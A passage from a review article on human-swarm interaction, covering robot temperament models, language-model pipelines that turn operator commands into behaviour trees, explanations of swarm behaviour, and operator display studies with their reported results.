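where τ is the robot's current value on one dimension, τ₀ its baseline, c a cue such as battery charge, c̄ the expected level of that cue, and β how strongly the robot responds to it. Take a drone with a baseline exploration of 0.6, an expected charge of 60 per cent and β = 0.5. When its charge falls to 20 per cent, its exploration falls to 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.6) = 0.4. An operator whose display still showed the baseline would expect it to range further than it does.

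A swarm's average can hide important differences between its drones. The average boldness of 200 drones is 0.5 if every drone has a value of 0.5, but also if 160 have a value of 0.4 and 40 have a value of 0.9. In the second case, the 40 bolder drones are much more likely to enter a collapsing building. Hunt proposes designing the distribution of values across the swarm, rather than any single robot's controller.

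Even the full distribution of temperaments is not enough to predict how the group will behave. Hunt acknowledges that the robots' movements, and therefore their encounters, are emergent and hard to predict from their temperaments, and that the same mixture may perform differently in another environment. Designers would therefore have to simulate the mission first.

Hunt also suggests some dimensions that apply to robots but not to animals. One is "initiative", or how far a robot acts on its own judgement instead of deferring to the operator. Another is "expressiveness", or how far it changes its movements to make its intentions clear, which makes it somewhat less efficient. These may matter more to an operator than the original five, but Hunt describes them as preliminary.

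### Patterns that have no name

All of these vocabularies use terms chosen in advance, but emergent behaviour can include patterns that nobody anticipated. Suppose the flock divides around the church tower. Abbass and Hunjet's ontology contains "splitting", but defines it as an action that a team needs to perform. An operator who read that the flock was splitting could not tell whether it was carrying out a tactic or losing cohesion.

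One solution is to let people name new patterns as they notice them. Van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Ontology-Based Reflective Communication for Shared Human-AI Recognition of Emergent Collaboration Patterns*, present an ontology for this, which they tested with people and a single robot instead of a swarm. The ontology's general concepts, such as actor, task, object and location, are fixed, but people can combine them to describe new patterns. In one pattern, a person clears small rocks from a pile and then waits while the robot removes the large ones.

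Ten students near the end of AI-related master's degrees watched 14 short videos of a person and a robot freeing an earthquake victim from under rocks. They described the patterns they saw by dragging blocks into two boxes on a screen, one for the situation and one for what the team did. Their descriptions generally made sense and at least partly matched the researchers' own.

The mismatches show what the students overlooked or struggled to describe. They often recorded that the robot was waiting for the person, but not when the person had to wait for the robot. They found it hard to express that the person was directing the robot, and described this in several ways. All of the students had difficulty working out what was happening in one video, where the action depended on what the person intended. They also left out details that they probably thought obvious but that a robot might not be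 able to fill in.

This is the only proposal discussed here that researchers report testing with people. Abbass and Hunjet's ontology and Hunt's temperaments are conceptual, *Onto4MAT* and *JSwarm* illustrate their ideas with shepherding examples, and the work on information markers used simulations without human participants. Van Zoelen and colleagues' experiment covered only the human half of the exchange, because no robot used the students' descriptions. The students also watched recordings rather than working with the robot, and had much more technical training than many emergency workers.

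The task would be harder with a swarm. Most of the students described the person and the robot separately at least some of the time, which left out the coordination between them. Describing each drone in a flock separately would leave out the split, as the drones' 200 separate reports do. The students also wanted to record what triggered an action and what followed from it, but the ontology had no way to express either. Van Zoelen and colleagues recommend adding both, along with simultaneous actions. An operator would need all three to define a pattern such as "the flock divides when it meets a tower" precisely enough for software to recognise it next time.

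## Do language models make swarms easier to command?

An operator has to learn a formal language such as JSwarm before using it. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, may remove that step by turning ordinary sentences into instructions that robots can run.

Commanding a swarm through a language model usually takes four stages, and a person can inspect something different at each. The command shows what the operator said. The program the model writes shows someone who can read it what each robot will do and when. A check shows whether the program obeys certain rules. Execution, in a simulator or in the air, shows what the group does.

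A language model can help by writing a program that the robots can run, that does what the operator meant, and that causes group behaviour the operator can foresee. Each of these is harder than the last. Researchers have tested the first often, the second sometimes and the third hardly at all.

### A model that writes the program, or a model on every robot

*LLM2Swarm* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2024) explored two ways of combining language models with swarms. In "indirect integration", a model writes the controller, the program that runs on each robot. In "direct integration", each robot has its own model, which reads the robot's sensor data and incoming messages and chooses the robot's next action or message.

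A controller can be checked before the robots use it. In LLM2Swarm, a simulator first tries to run the controller and returns any syntax errors to the model. The user then watches the simulated robots and describes how their behaviour differs from what was intended. Finally, a model looks for security flaws. In one demonstration, a model that was given two example controllers wrote a new one that made the robots gather in the centre of an arena and spread out again after 150 time steps.

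A person still had to do the second check. When Strobel and colleagues showed ChatGPT-4o a video of robots moving at random and asked whether they were flocking, it incorrectly answered yes. Newer models may be better at this.

In a demonstration of direct integration, simulated robots wandered over a field and discussed whether it contained more crops or weeds. Their prompt included an instruction to discuss anything unusual, but no list of possible faults. The robots still reported that their own wheels seemed stuck, that one robot was seeing only weeds, and that there were injured people on the field. This could be useful in a flood, where nobody can list every surprise in advance.

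However, the operator of such a swarm has no finished program to read or test. Strobel and colleagues argue that messages in ordinary language make the swarm more transparent, but warn that a model's responses are probabilistic, so the intended behaviour is not guaranteed. The operator might also be unable to tell from the messages of 200 drones that the flock was about to split.

Each simulated robot used an external copy of GPT-4o instead of running a model onboard. Strobel and colleagues present their work as demonstrations, which show that a model can produce valid and suitable programs, but not how often it does. Later work has connected the leading robot of a Self-organizing Nervous System to an external model, without a person involved.

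### One instruction, four behaviour trees

Many systems ask the model for a behaviour tree, a readable tree of conditions and actions that determines what a robot does next. Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *BTGenBot-2*, explain how one runs. At regular intervals, a signal called a tick starts at the top of the tree and travels down its branches from left to right. Each part that it reaches returns "success", "failure" or "running", which means not finished yet. Two common kinds of junction direct the tick:

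- A **sequence** tries its branches in order and stops at the first that fails or is still running.
- A **fallback** tries its branches in order and stops at the first that succeeds or is still running.

Suppose the operator in the flood says, "Search the school, and if you find someone, stop and signal." The model might write this tree, which every drone runs for itself:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
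│   ├── Condition: my camera shows a person
│   ├── Action: stop
│   └── Action: signal red
└── Action: search the school
```

While a drone's camera shows nobody, the condition fails, so the sequence fails and the fallback moves on to searching. When a person appears, the condition succeeds, so the drone stops and turns on a red light.

The instruction is ambiguous, because "you" could mean one drone or the whole swarm. The model could also make mistakes. A syntax check that allows only a fixed list of conditions and actions would treat four possible trees as follows:

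| What the model writes | Syntax check | What happens at the school |
|---|---|---|
| The tree above | Accepts | A drone that finds someone stops, and the others keep searching |
| The same tree, but a neighbour's red light also meets the condition | Accepts | The stop spreads from drone to drone until the whole flock is hovering |
| The first tree with its two main branches swapped | Accepts | Drones fly over people without stopping, because "search" is still running and the tick never reaches the camera |
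| The first tree with an added action, "rescue person", which is not on the list | Rejects | The drones don't receive the program |

The check catches actions that the drones don't have, and would also catch a missing bracket or tag. It misses the swapped branches, which are wrong under any reading of the instruction. The second tree is wrong only if the operator meant a single drone, and the software can't determine that without clarification from the operator.

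Even if the operator meant the first tree and gets it, the drones may behave unexpectedly, because the tree doesn't show how they carry out "search the school". Suppose this action uses Reynolds's flocking rules. A drone is flying at 5 metres per second, and two of its five neighbours have stopped above people while the other three are flying alongside it. The neighbours' average velocity is 3 metres per second, so with an alignment weight of 0.1 the drone slows to 4.8 in one step. Attraction also pulls it back towards the stopped drones. If many people are stranded in one part of the school, the flock may bunch up there and leave the rest unsearched.

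### CommandSwarm: from speech to a checked tree

Majeed and Majid (2026), in *CommandSwarm*, built a complete chain from a spoken or typed command to a behaviour tree for a swarm:

1. A translation model turns the command into English.
2. A safety classifier rejects commands that are unsafe or outside the system's purpose.
3. A language model receives the command, a list of every permitted action and condition, and the required format. It writes a tree in XML, a text format that marks each part with tags.
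4. A parser, which is an ordinary program with fixed rules, rejects the tree if the XML is faulty, a required part is missing or any action or condition is not on the list.
5. A simulator runs the accepted tree.

This design sensibly leaves the final decision to the parser, which always gives the same answer for the same tree. But the parser doesn't compare the tree with the command.

Majeed and Majid first tried 11 small open models on five commands, such as wandering until a target appears, approaching it and turning red. They tested the best three on 50 more examples, then further trained one of them, Falcon3-Instruct-10B, on 2,063 artificial pairs of commands and trees. The table compares this model before and after this training. Similarity is a BLEU score, which measures how much wording a tree shares with a reference tree, up to a maximum of 1.

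| Examples in the prompt | Trees accepted, before | Trees accepted, after | Similarity, before | Similarity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 0.267 | 0.663 |
| One | 86% | 92% | 0.765 | 0.805 |
| Two | 94% | 98% | 0.761 | 0.777 |

The training made the most difference when the prompt contained no examples. Majeed and Majid consider this important because operators should not have to supply examples. But a developer could put the same two examples into every prompt, and training would then yield only two more accepted trees out of 50.

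These results measure whether the programs were valid, but nobody scored whether the accepted trees carried out the commands, and no operators took part. Similarity of wording is a poor substitute for scoring behaviour, because swapping the branches of the school tree changes none of its words but stops the drones from reacting to people. Two trees with different wording can also produce the same behaviour. Majeed and Majid acknowledge this weakness and plan to add checks of meaning and to score simulated runs. They didn't test the safety classifier separately.

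Errors can also arise in translation, before the model writes anything. The classifier, the model and the parser all work from the English version of the command, so a mistranslation may pass every later check unless the operator sees the translation. Translation takes about 4 seconds on average for speech with the chosen model, and 5.5 seconds for typed text. A drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 20 metres in 4 seconds, so even a well-timed command may take effect too late.

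### Checking what a program means

Behaviour trees written by language models can have valid syntax and still very often be wrong. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on writing programs in 18 specialised languages, including behaviour trees for robots. On average, only 0.73 per cent of the behaviour trees passed a check of their meaning, although many more passed the syntax check. The failures included wrongly arranged branches, missing actions and faulty data transfers between parts of the tree. Giving the models similar trees to consult made their output look more correct but did not ensure that the branches were arranged correctly.

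Izzo and colleagues had far better results with a small model trained specifically to write behaviour trees. It succeeded on 90.38 per cent of 52 simulated navigation and handling tasks without an example in the prompt. The two studies used different tests. Zhou and colleagues compared the structure of each tree with a reference and did not run any robots, so they may have rejected some trees that would have worked. They also left out the leading closed models, which may perform better. Izzo and colleagues tested whether each tree completed its task, but none of the tasks involved a swarm.

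The system can also repair a tree during a mission. If an action fails and the tree has no workable alternative, the model writes a new branch. This may save the mission, but an operator who approved the original tree may no longer know what the robot will do. If every drone in a swarm could do this, the operator might soon be supervising many different programs.

A stricter check can test the order of events. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, combine a language model with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Their central planner uses rules of this form:

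□(event → ◇response)

The square means "always" and the diamond means "eventually", so whenever the event occurs, the response must follow at some point. If the event is "a drone's camera shows a person" and the response is "that drone signals red", the rule excludes the tree with swapped branches. It allows both readings of "you", because the drone that finds a person signals in both. It also allows a signal an hour later, since "eventually" sets no deadline. People have to write such rules, and in this system experts derived them from emergency plans.

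Chen and colleagues' system still relied heavily on the operator. In a simulated emergency at a chemical plant, one person supervised 40 robots and made 140 inputs in 11 minutes, or about one every 5 seconds. When the researchers removed human checking, the system's score for plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9.

### Auto-HSI: an interface for each operator

*Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to build the operator's controls. The operator makes a gesture in front of a camera and describes what the swarm should do in response. The model then writes or edits a state machine, a program that lists a robot's possible states and the events that move it from one to another. An upward swipe, for example, might switch the robots to "move forward". The software sends faulty code back to the model, and the operator can try the result in a simulator and ask for changes.

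During live operation, software compares each gesture with the recorded ones and broadcasts the match to the robots, without using the model. The same gesture therefore triggers the same code until the operator asks for a change. This should make the controls easier to learn than if a model interpreted every command from scratch.

Nazzari and colleagues first tested the parts separately. The software recognised 94.4 per cent of 656 test gestures. To test the code, they described 15 behaviours to three language models in varying detail and compared the robots' target positions with those from hand-written programs. The positions matched closely enough in 91.4 per cent of 270 trials. New shapes were the hardest, with a success rate of about 69 per cent when the description was not highly detailed.

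This test goes further than CommandSwarm's because it measures what the program tells the robots to do, so it gives some evidence that the model can write the intended program. But the researchers fixed the meaning of each description beforehand, and an operator's own words may be vaguer.

Three operators then used their own versions of the interface to control 50 simulated ground robots. The tasks were to push a ball into a goal, squeeze the formation through a maze, and split the robots into two groups to score two goals at once. Each operator did each task once under normal conditions and once with random errors in the robots' wheel speeds. The operators completed all 18 trials.

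| Task | Time, normal | Time, with errors | Gestures, normal | Gestures, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | 157–241 s | 270–549 s | 22–36 | 46–164 |
| Maze | 123–237 s | 153–197 s | 23–49 | 27–46 |
| Two goals | 125–210 s | 270–720 s | 26–54 | 71–205 |

The wheel errors made the ball tasks much harder, because operators had to go back for balls that slipped out of the formation. One operator needed 26 gestures to score two goals under normal conditions and 205 with the errors. The operator's success after so many corrections shows that they could see what was going wrong, but not that they could predict it. In the maze, operators found a suitable shape by trial and error.

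All of them watched the robots from above. Nazzari and colleagues say operators are highly unlikely to have this view in real use. Losing it could matter a great deal, because untrained people in the 2016 experiment by Kapellmann-Zafra and colleagues did far better when they could see the whole arena. Auto-HSI also depends on external tracking and a central base station, although its developers hope to move it to a self-organising swarm.

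The experiment did not compare the personal interfaces with a standard one, so it can't show that personalisation made the swarm easier to command. The system is meant for untrained operators, but a note about the data mentions authors' faces in the experiment videos. So at least some of the three operators probably knew the system well.

A language model can write code that runs but doesn't do what the operator meant. In one demonstration, the operator paused the robots and asked for two new gestures, one to deform the formation vertically and one to deform it horizontally. The new code ran, but both gestures had the same effect. The operator explained the problem, and the model corrected it by changing one line. The original request took 62 seconds and the correction took 25. An operator watching from above can easily spot such a mistake, but one who can see only part of the flock might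 take much longer.

### Asking the operator before the robots move

Software can also show the operator its interpretation before sending the command. In *SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025), the operator enters keywords and chooses among four suggested commands. For "move", "forward" and "patrol", the suggestions might be to patrol the area, or to move forward, left or right and patrol. These differ in direction, but for the instruction about the school, the suggestions would need to include both stopping one drone and stopping them all.

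Eumi and colleagues report high user satisfaction, but their software calculates satisfaction with a formula, and they leave large user studies to future work. In one of their examples, a user entered "run right", and the part of the system that identifies intentions gave a mismatched response, "Patrol mode activated". The tests therefore don't establish how often the system finds the intended command.

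Operators can also correct a finished plan. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) reports that its system successfully replanned in 97 per cent of the cases that operators flagged. This is evidence that people can steer a model towards the plan they want once they notice a problem, but it doesn't show how many faulty plans they missed. Compared with writing code by hand, the system also shortened missions by 64.2 per cent and lowered workload. Emergency workers are more likely to use a map and buttons than to write code, so a comparison with that kind of interface would be more informative.

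Chen and colleagues also studied workload, with 18 volunteers, 15 of them non-specialists. The non-specialists took 48 seconds to plan with the system and 101 seconds without it. The abstract reports 49 per cent less physiological stress with the system, but in the results that figure is the fall in workload ratings on the NASA Task Load Index, and the reported reduction in stress is 11.2 per cent.

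The same paper comes closest to testing whether people can foresee what a swarm will do. It defines a plan's predictability as people's ability to work out the whole plan from part of it, and reports a score of nearly 98 per cent. But these plans were sequences of tasks, such as inspecting a site, clearing debris, rescuing a person and monitoring the result. Someone who knows that rescue follows clearing may still be unable to foresee which robots will go, or whether the group will stay together on the way.

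## What should a swarm be able to explain?

Operators most need an explanation when a swarm does something unexpected, such as stopping on the way to a search area or missing a casualty. They may ask where the robots are, whether the robots agree, or why the swarm took one route rather than another. Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, collected such questions from people who study and build swarms.

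### What experts ask when a swarm fails

Naiseh and colleagues advertised an online questionnaire on two research mailing lists, and 32 people opened it. They excluded four people with less than a year's experience of swarm robotics and two who didn't finish, which left 26. About three-quarters were researchers, lecturers or PhD students, and the rest worked in industry.

The questionnaire described a drone swarm looking for survivors after a hurricane, and presented two failures. In one, the swarm suddenly stopped before reaching its destination. In the other, it searched an area but didn't find every casualty. The experts suggested explanations for these failures and wrote down the questions they would ask to find the fault. Naiseh and colleagues sorted the answers into six categories:

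| Category | Explanations | Questions | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 24 | 18 | What percentage of the robots agree? |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 | Is the route free of collisions? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | How accurate is the information the robots exchange? |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | What are the limits of the sensors? |
| Scheduling | 14 | 8 | Why does this group have this task? |
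| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 | How did the designers choose the swarm's size? |

Consensus and path planning account for 32 of the 57 questions. The experts wanted to know why the swarm had made a decision and how many robots supported it. They often blamed poor communication but seldom asked about it, so a system that only answers questions might never mention a likely cause.

No real swarm had failed, so the experts were guessing. One thought the drones had stopped to charge their batteries, and another thought they hadn't stopped but were avoiding obstacles. The scenario gave no way to tell who was right, so the counts show only which causes come to an expert's mind. Naiseh and colleagues did not survey working operators or test whether any explanation helped anyone. Many of the answers also assume that the swarm has a planned route or schedule, which a flock following Reynolds's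 rules does not have.

### Why a group is harder to explain than one robot

*HEXAR* (2026) presents a design for explaining a single robot. It has several explainers, each covering one or more parts of the robot, such as navigation or task planning, and a selector that chooses which one should answer a question. If a lone drone stops, the selector can pass "Why did you stop?" to the navigation explainer. The answer is limited by the information the robot makes available, but the cause probably lies in some part of the robot.

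In a swarm, the cause may instead lie in how the robots affect one another and how their surroundings affect them, as *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) points out. The evidence is then spread across many robots.

Suppose the 200 drones in the flood have searched the town centre and are voting on whether to search the north or south bank of the river next. Each drone sends its vote to a base station, which releases the swarm once 120 drones support the same bank. Every ten seconds, each drone compares its vote with those of the drones in radio range and changes it if most of them disagree.

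The drones are hovering in two groups of 100, on either side of the church tower, which blocks radio messages between the groups. Everyone west of the tower supports the north bank, and everyone east of it supports the south bank. Each drone therefore finds that its neighbours agree with it, so none of them changes its vote and the search stalls. The software could explain this in three ways:

| Kind of explanation | Operator's question | Answer |
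|---|---|---|
| Robot-level | Why is drone 17 hovering? | It is waiting for the swarm to agree. All 12 drones in its range support the north bank, and so does drone 17. |
| Group-level | Why has the search stopped? | The vote is tied at 100 to 100, and a bank needs 120 votes. The tower is stopping the two groups from influencing each other. |
| Contrastive | Why is the swarm hovering and not searching the north bank? | The north bank is 20 votes short. |

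The robot-level answer is true, but an operator who reads it may think the swarm has nearly agreed. Reading all 200 robot-level answers would reveal the tie but not how the tower contributed to it. The base station can report the tie from the votes alone, but to report the tower's effect, it also needs data on which drones can hear which.

A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened instead of another, so the right answer depends on the alternative the operator has in mind. If the operator expected the swarm to leave for the north bank, they need to know about the 20 missing votes, and could order 20 eastern drones to change their votes. An operator who expected the vote to settle by itself needs to know about the tower, and could move the drones to where the groups can communicate.

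Some experts in the xSwarm survey asked contrastive questions, such as why one group of robots was better for a task than another group. Others asked "what if" questions about swapping the groups' tasks. To answer these, the software has to predict what the swarm would do under a different command.

### Filtering the robots' explanations

If every drone explained each of its decisions, the operator would have no time to read the explanations. Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues (2021), in *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI*, present the Human-Agent Explainability Architecture (HAEXA), which places an assistant program between the robots and the operator. It works in three steps:

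1. Each robot compares its current beliefs and intentions, meaning its stored facts and adopted plans, with its previous ones. If enough of them have changed, it produces an explanation.
2. The assistant collects these explanations, corrects contradictions and adds information that a single robot could not have.
3. The assistant filters the explanations and shows the operator the rest.

For beliefs, the first step uses the formula

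change = (B without B_old) ∪ (B_old without B)

where B is the set of current beliefs and B_old the set of previous ones. Take a delivery drone that believed "package 1 is waiting" and "my battery is full". It now believes "another drone has delivered package 1" and "my battery is full". One belief is new and one has gone, so the size of the change is 2. If the threshold is 1, the drone produces an explanation. When it has had to abandon a plan, it can add a contrast, for instance that it is flying to package 2 instead of package 1 because another drone has delivered package 1.

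A static filter removes every explanation below a fixed priority. An adaptive filter responds to how many explanations are waiting. Above the lowest of three thresholds, it removes contrasts such as "instead of package 1". Above the middle threshold, it reduces the number of explanations, and above the highest it does both. The operator therefore loses the contrasts when the most explanations are waiting, even though a contrast may be the part that answers the question.

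In their first experiment, in 2020, Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues showed 27 students a simulation of delivery drones with no explanations, detailed explanations or filtered ones (*Human-agent Explainability*). Students who received explanations rated their own understanding at a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for those who received none. Filtering made students less likely to say the busiest part had too many details. But it didn't make them feel they understood more, and ratings on one question tended to favour the detailed version.

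In the 2021 experiment, 90 people watched the simulation online in three groups of 30, each with some kind of filter. Afterwards, they rated how well they understood the simulation and estimated how many packages the drones had delivered and how many problems had occurred.

| Average result | Static filter | Adaptive filter | Adaptive filter with contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of own understanding (out of 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
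| Estimated deliveries (correct answer: 30) | 15.0 | 20.1 | 24.1 |
| Estimated problems (correct answer: 12) | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |

The third group's ratings were significantly higher than the first group's, but not the second's, so the experiment does not show that adding contrasts improves on adaptive filtering alone. Even the third group, which rated its understanding highly, missed about a third of the problems on average. Mualla and colleagues concluded that participants tended to overestimate their understanding. The estimates also measure only whether people noticed events, since someone could count every delivery correctly without knowing why any drone changed course.

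Naiseh and colleagues summarise this work as showing that people preferred filtered explanations, which increased their trust and understanding. But the first experiment produced mixed results on filtering, and the second found no significant difference in trust between the groups.

Filtering also can't supply a cause that is missing from the robots' reports. If the assistant cut the 200 explanations of the tied vote to the five most important, the operator might read five times that a drone's neighbours agree with it. To explain the tie, the assistant would have to combine the votes and radio links into a new explanation. HAEXA allows this, since its assistant has an overview of all the robots. However, the experiments used at most ten delivery drones and did not test explanations of a group pattern.

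### How much detail can an operator use?

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) added explanations to Drone Response, an emergency system. In an early design exercise with 26 students, 83 per cent could not understand or check all the simultaneous events.

The researchers then designed a short and a detailed form of explanation. The short form appears next to the drone on the map and shows an event and the drone's response, for example that the drone has detected mist and is flying lower and slower. The detailed form adds a box with more information and images from the drone's camera. To save the operator's attention, the software shows this box only when the drone's confidence in its decision is low.

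Seventy-eight crowd workers with no drone expertise each watched one of five recorded missions, which were about 90 seconds long. Seven people with drone experience watched all five. After a drone explained its behaviour, the researchers paused the video and asked viewers what was happening.

In two of the videos, one drone correctly reported a person while another reported mist that wasn't there. With short explanations, 64 per cent of crowd workers were aware of both reports and understood the drones' responses, compared with 48 per cent with detailed explanations. The paper gives no significance test for this difference, which could easily be due to chance with an average of only 16 crowd workers per video. The short explanations also didn't make the task feel easier. Median workload on a version of the NASA Task Load Index was 86 out of 100 with short explanations and 84.5 with detailed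 ones.

Viewers had more trouble understanding a mission when a drone was wrong. In one video, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it. Crowd workers correctly answered 23 per cent of questions about the state of this mission, compared with 62.5 per cent when a single drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experienced viewers also believed the object was a person.

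Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without question. But every video included explanations, so the study can't show whether people would have caught more errors without them. Of the 15 complaints about recognising things in the drones' video, 10 came from people who watched this mission, so the misidentified object may also have been hard to see.

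The rule for showing details has a weakness too. In the version with short explanations, the drone wrongly detected mist with high confidence, so the software left out the camera images that could have exposed the mistake. Viewers could still check the drones' live video. When there was one event, more than 80 per cent of crowd workers did so or wanted to, but when there were two, only about 20 per cent reported watching both videos.

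Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend giving about four pieces of information at a time, putting uncertain or dangerous actions first, and prompting the operator to check the video when a drone is unsure. Their missions had four drones and at most two simultaneous events. If only one drone in 50 had something to report, a swarm of 200 would produce four explanations at once. The explanations in the study covered each drone's own decisions, so the study doesn't show how much detail people can use about a split or a tied vote.

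### Explaining how robots work together

More recent work explains cooperation directly. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) studied simulated agents that had learned by trial and reward and acted on what each could sense nearby. The researchers' software records the order in which each agent completes its tasks and joins these records into one diagram.

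Suppose one robot puts out a fire, another opens a door, and the two then free a victim together. The diagram has arrows from the fire to the victim and from the door to the victim, but none between the fire and the door, because neither robot's record shows which came first. If a third robot delivered water, the diagram doesn't show whether that happened before or after the rescue. If a user asked when the robots free the victim, the software would answer that the fire must be out and the door open, and that the water *may* need to have arrived.

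Boggess and colleagues compared these joint diagrams with separate ones for each agent. Twenty people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the joint diagrams and 3.1 with the separate ones. They rated the joint diagrams significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness, so their ratings barely reflected how much more they had learned.

In a second experiment, 21 people received answers to "when", "why not" and "what next" questions about four robots with four tasks, then predicted what the robots would do. They made significantly more correct predictions with the new method for all three kinds of question. Correct predictions are better evidence of understanding than ratings, although the task was much simpler than supervising a swarm.

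The method handled up to nine agents in the researchers' tests. It describes only the tasks that agents complete. No drone completes anything in the tied vote, so the diagram would end without showing why.

### When is an explanation faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the behaviour. Boggess and colleagues prove that their diagrams never contradict the order in which an agent completed its tasks, and that each diagram includes every agent's full sequence. This guarantee covers one recorded run, and in a search-and-rescue test with nine agents, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams.

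The word "must" in the software's answers is also less certain than it sounds, because it summarises simulated runs. If the robots happened to put out the fire first in every run, the answer would be that the fire must be out, even if they could have freed the victim while it burned. The word "may" is more cautious, but answers that use it can be useless. In one warehouse test, the answer contained 153 conditions, all uncertain.

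Experts in the xSwarm survey said that faithful explanations are hard to produce because information from the robots may be missing or out of date. If 25 eastern drones drifted around the tower and changed their votes after their last report, the operator would still read that the vote was tied. One expert suggested measuring how truthful an explanation is before showing it, and another suggested withholding explanations that no longer match the swarm's state. Showing how old the information is would be a less drastic remedy.

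Another difficulty is that language models can write convincing explanations that give the wrong cause. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this in a simulated search and rescue with two agents. Their software builds a decision tree that imitates an agent's behaviour. It then gives the language model the branch that led to the agent's current action and prompts it to explain the action in ordinary language.

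The branch made a large difference when an action was consistent with both exploring every room first and clearing rubble as soon as it appeared. GPT-4 tended to classify such actions as clearing rubble. When the agents were exploring, it named the right strategy in 18 of 20 cases if given the branch, and in none if given only examples of the agent's past behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 people to predict an agent's next action. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times higher with the tree-based explanations than with none. But participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained false statements. They also showed no significant preference for the tree-based explanations over those written from past behaviour, even though the ones from past behaviour led to much worse predictions. In interviews, some said they liked an explanation as much or more even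 though it didn't fit the agent's strategy.

The decision tree only imitates the agent, so Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations may not describe the agent's real decision process. They argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful, just as people can predict a pet's behaviour with a rough idea of what it wants. But a rough idea is risky when the operator has to fix something. If the software wrongly attributed the stalled search to low batteries, the operator would still correctly predict that the drones would keep hovering. But the operator would then send them home to charge, and the vote would still be tied when they came back.

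A simulation could help tell these explanations apart if it reproduces the drones' positions and radio links well enough. Developers could run the vote many times with the tower and many times without it. If the vote usually settles without the tower but not with it, that is good evidence that the tower caused the stall. If fully charged drones stall just as often, the batteries were not the cause.

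## Which displays help operators follow a swarm?

Operators usually ask for an explanation after they notice something odd, and what they notice depends on the display. An individual display shows every robot, usually as a dot moving across a map. A summary display shows the group as a whole instead of individual robots, for example with an outline around it or an icon for each collective.

Designers have tried many kinds of summary, and Roundtree and colleagues describe several, including ellipses around a flock, a single icon that shows a group's power level, task and size, and a ring around the hub that stretches in the direction with more support. Every summary leaves something out. For example, if the flock in the flood divided around the church tower, an ellipse around all 200 drones could make it look like one large flock with the tower in the middle.

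Early comparisons of displays gave conflicting results. In a 2018 experiment, people did worse with summary displays when they had to send a swarm somewhere or keep it away from something. But in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* (2016), by Walker, Lewis and Sycara, a summary display worked as well or better when communication capacity varied.

### Every drone or one icon

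In 2020, Roundtree and colleagues compared the two kinds of display on the task described earlier, in which one operator helps four collectives of 200 simulated drones choose sites. The best sites were close to the hub in easy trials and farther away in hard ones.

The individual display showed all 800 drones as dots, coloured yellow if they were uncommitted, green if they favoured a site, and blue if they had committed to one or were moving to it. The summary display showed each collective as a rectangle instead of showing individual drones. The rectangle had a quarter for each of these four states, and a quarter grew brighter as more drones entered its state. Each site had an icon that was half green and half blue. A brighter green meant a more valuable site, and a brighter blue meant more support.

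With either display, operators could open small windows to read the exact numbers. They also had the same three commands, which let them send ten more drones to investigate a site, tell a collective to abandon a site, or order a collective to move once 30 per cent of its drones supported a site.

Starting 50 seconds into each trial, the researchers asked operators a situation awareness question every minute. The questions tested perception ("What collectives are investigating Target 3?"), comprehension (which collective had majority support for a site) and projection (whether support for a site would decrease). The analysis covered 28 people with each display.

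| Average result | Individual display | Summary display | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception questions correct | 59% | 92% | Yes |
| Comprehension questions correct | 72% | 88% | Yes |
| Projection questions correct | 65% | 90% | Yes |
| Decisions for the best site | 75% | 88% | Yes |
| Time per decision | 4.3 minutes | 4.0 minutes | Yes |
| Value of the chosen site (67 to 100) | 90.3 | 92.1 | No |
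| Workload (out of 100) | 62 | 57 | No |

The probe results matter most because they measure what operators knew. If all the projection questions were yes-or-no questions, like the example, a score of 65 per cent would not be far above guessing, while 90 per cent would show that operators could predict well.

Operators with the summary display also rated their own understanding higher, at 5.8 out of 7 compared with 4.9. In this experiment, operators' ratings agreed with their measured knowledge, at least when comparing group averages.

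Without an operator, the simulated collectives chose the best site about 74 per cent of the time and took 4.8 minutes per decision. Operators with the individual display sped up decisions but barely improved their accuracy, while those with the summary display improved both speed and accuracy.

Although the success rates differed, the average value of the chosen sites was similar with both displays. A decision counted as a success only if the collective moved to the best site. The tests of success and speed also treated all 672 decisions as independent, although each person made twelve of them, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

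### What the workload score hides

The total score on the NASA Task Load Index was about five points lower with the summary display than with the individual display, entirely because of the performance item, on which a high score means poor performance. This item contributed 10.7 points to the individual display's total and 5.1 to the summary display's. Without it, the totals would be 51.5 and 52.0.

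Roundtree and colleagues interpret the higher score on this item as better performance with the individual display. The standard reading fits the other results better, since operators with the summary display chose the best site more often.

Mental demand was significantly higher with the summary display. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that operators had to work harder to find out what a collective was doing when they couldn't watch its drones. A display can therefore give operators more accurate knowledge while making them think harder.

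### Two universities, two groups

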